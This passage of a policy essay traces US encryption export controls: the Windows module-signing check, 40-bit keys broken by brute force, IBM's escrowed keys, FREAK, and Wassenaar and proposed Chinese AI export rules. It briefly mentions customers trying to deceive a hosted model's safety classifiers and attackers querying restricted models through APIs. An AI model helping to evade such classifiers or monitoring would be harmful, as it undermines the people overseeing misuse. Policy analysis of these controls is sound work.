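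The researcher Nicko van Someren had already reported at a cryptography conference in 1998 that the key was easy to replace. The check therefore lasted about three years from the government's decision until this flaw became public, compared with roughly eight months for Bones. This comparison modestly favours controlling the connection over withholding the part. Nobody seems to have counted how many people installed unsigned modules before or after the flaw became known. Foreign developers never had to use CryptoAPI, because a program could contain its own encryption. The check restricted the easier option, a single foreign module that would have served every application that relied on Windows for encryption.

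Windows ran the check on users' computers, where a skilled person could alter it. A company that hosts a component can enforce a connection much more firmly. For example, customers can try to deceive Fable 5's classifiers but cannot replace them.

### Who went without strong encryption

The export rules could do little about the most capable targets, because major powers designed their own encryption, some of it unbreakable in practice. Smaller countries and companies were more likely to buy a finished product, and American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales.

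Critics of the rules pointed to a survey by the security company Trusted Information Systems, which had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, many of them foreign. The National Research Council reviewed brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found serious weaknesses. A British product accepted single-character keys, and an Israeli one had a "super-password" known to its maker. But American products were not necessarily better. A magazine reviewer with no training in encryption opened the protected files of four out of eight popular American programs in less than two hours.

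Most of the foreign products only encrypted data, so people had to find them, install them and remember to use them. A 1996 government study found no non-American manufacturer that made general-purpose software with encryption. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had noticeably slowed the use of encryption around the world. It acknowledged that Americans, who could legally buy strong encryption, rarely used it either, so some of the slow uptake abroad must have had other causes.

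The council warned that foreign competitors would fill the gap if strict controls continued, Tech Monitor reported at the time. By 1999 they had begun to do so. Schneier wrote that the rules had led to some excellent products from companies outside the United States. Eric Young had gone on to write SSLeay, a free code library for encrypting web connections, which the Mozilla browser used. RSA, a leading American supplier, then opened a branch in Brisbane to get around the export rules and hired Young and his colleague Tim Hudson to work there (Linux Today's *Down Under and Out of Reach*).

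Ordinary users were slower to get strong encryption. The rules made it easy to export mass-market software with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each additional bit doubles that number. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations and a few larger machines to try keys until he found the one protecting a sample order to Netscape's online shop, which took eight days. A few months later, an MIT student did the same in eight days with a single $83,000 computer.

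Major products still came with 40-bit encryption for years:

| Product | Encryption |
|---|---|
| Netscape Navigator, downloaded (1996) | 40-bit |
| Netscape Navigator, boxed, sold only in the US and Canada (1996) | up to 128-bit or stronger |
| Windows NT 4 (1996) | 40-bit unless the user replaced the module |
| Internet Explorer 4 and 5, international versions | 40-bit |
| Internet Explorer 5.01, international version | 56-bit |
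| The same Internet Explorer versions, from January 2000 | 128-bit if the user installed an upgrade |

The cases in the first and third rows also affected Americans. They could legally use strong encryption, but downloading the weak version of Navigator was much easier than buying the strong version in a box, so the weak version was far more common in the United States too. Companies also had little reason to maintain a separate product for the domestic market when about half their sales were abroad.

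The removal of encryption from exported software is the clearest evidence that withholding a replaceable component can still change what people do. Anyone determined enough could find strong encryption, but most people used whatever came with their software. That helped intelligence agencies, because criminals and foreign officials often use the defaults too. It also exposed many people who had nothing to hide from the government. The National Research Council describes a break-in at a multinational company's support office in China, where the intruders apparently copied computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules had hindered this because a Chinese company owned the site.

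IBM tried to separate these two effects in Lotus Notes. The international edition used 64-bit keys but attached 24 bits of each key in a form that only the US government could read. The government then had to search for only the other 40 bits, while anyone else had to search about 17 million times as many keys. This suited people who feared thieves, but not those who wanted privacy from the US government.

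In January 2000 the government relaxed the rules enough for Microsoft to ship 128-bit encryption worldwide. A further rule in October removed the 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries (Federal Register, 2000). The Commerce Department said it did not want American exporters to be at a disadvantage after the EU loosened its own rules. Products with an open interface for adding encryption also became easier to export to those countries. For the rest of the world, regulators still restricted them more tightly than ordinary commercial products with strong encryption built in.

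After the rules changed, existing software still had to be upgraded. Internet Explorer users had to install the stronger encryption themselves, and website owners had to replace their weak keys. Export rules had also limited one type of key used to set up secure connections to 512 bits. In August 1999 a team broke a key of that length using about 300 workstations and PCs, plus a Cray supercomputer for the final step. The following month Schneier listed well-known sites that still used 512-bit keys, including Travelocity and Microsoft's own online store. American sites were free to use longer keys, so the export rules were not the only reason. In 2015, researchers showed in an attack called FREAK that many websites still accepted export-grade keys and that some browsers could be tricked into using them.

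### Two later sets of export controls

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export controls, added rules on "intrusion software", meaning code that evades or defeats a computer's defences to take data or change what a program does. The rules cover platforms that generate, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and technology for developing it, but not finished exploits or other intrusion software itself.

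Wassenaar's controls on intrusion platforms resemble the rule on "crypto with a hole", because they target what makes many interchangeable parts usable. Controlling the platform rather than individual exploits makes some sense, since CVE-GENIE could rebuild an ordinary exploit for about $5. But security researchers objected that the controls on technology could stop them from sharing details of a flaw with colleagues abroad, and in 2017 the member countries exempted vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents. The controls suit companies that sell intrusion platforms to governments, because those companies have customers, contracts and an address. They would probably not have stopped ARTEX, because Wassenaar's rules generally exempt software that is already in the public domain, and China is not a member.

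On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that preventing misuse is one of several aims. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The exemption avoids the State Department's situation in 1994, when it was still ruling on software whose missing part was free to download. However, the controls would also not cover the open-weight models and attack frameworks that criminals already use.

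The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not using one through a website, app or API. A foreign attacker could therefore still send requests to a restricted Chinese model, though the company running it could monitor and block them.
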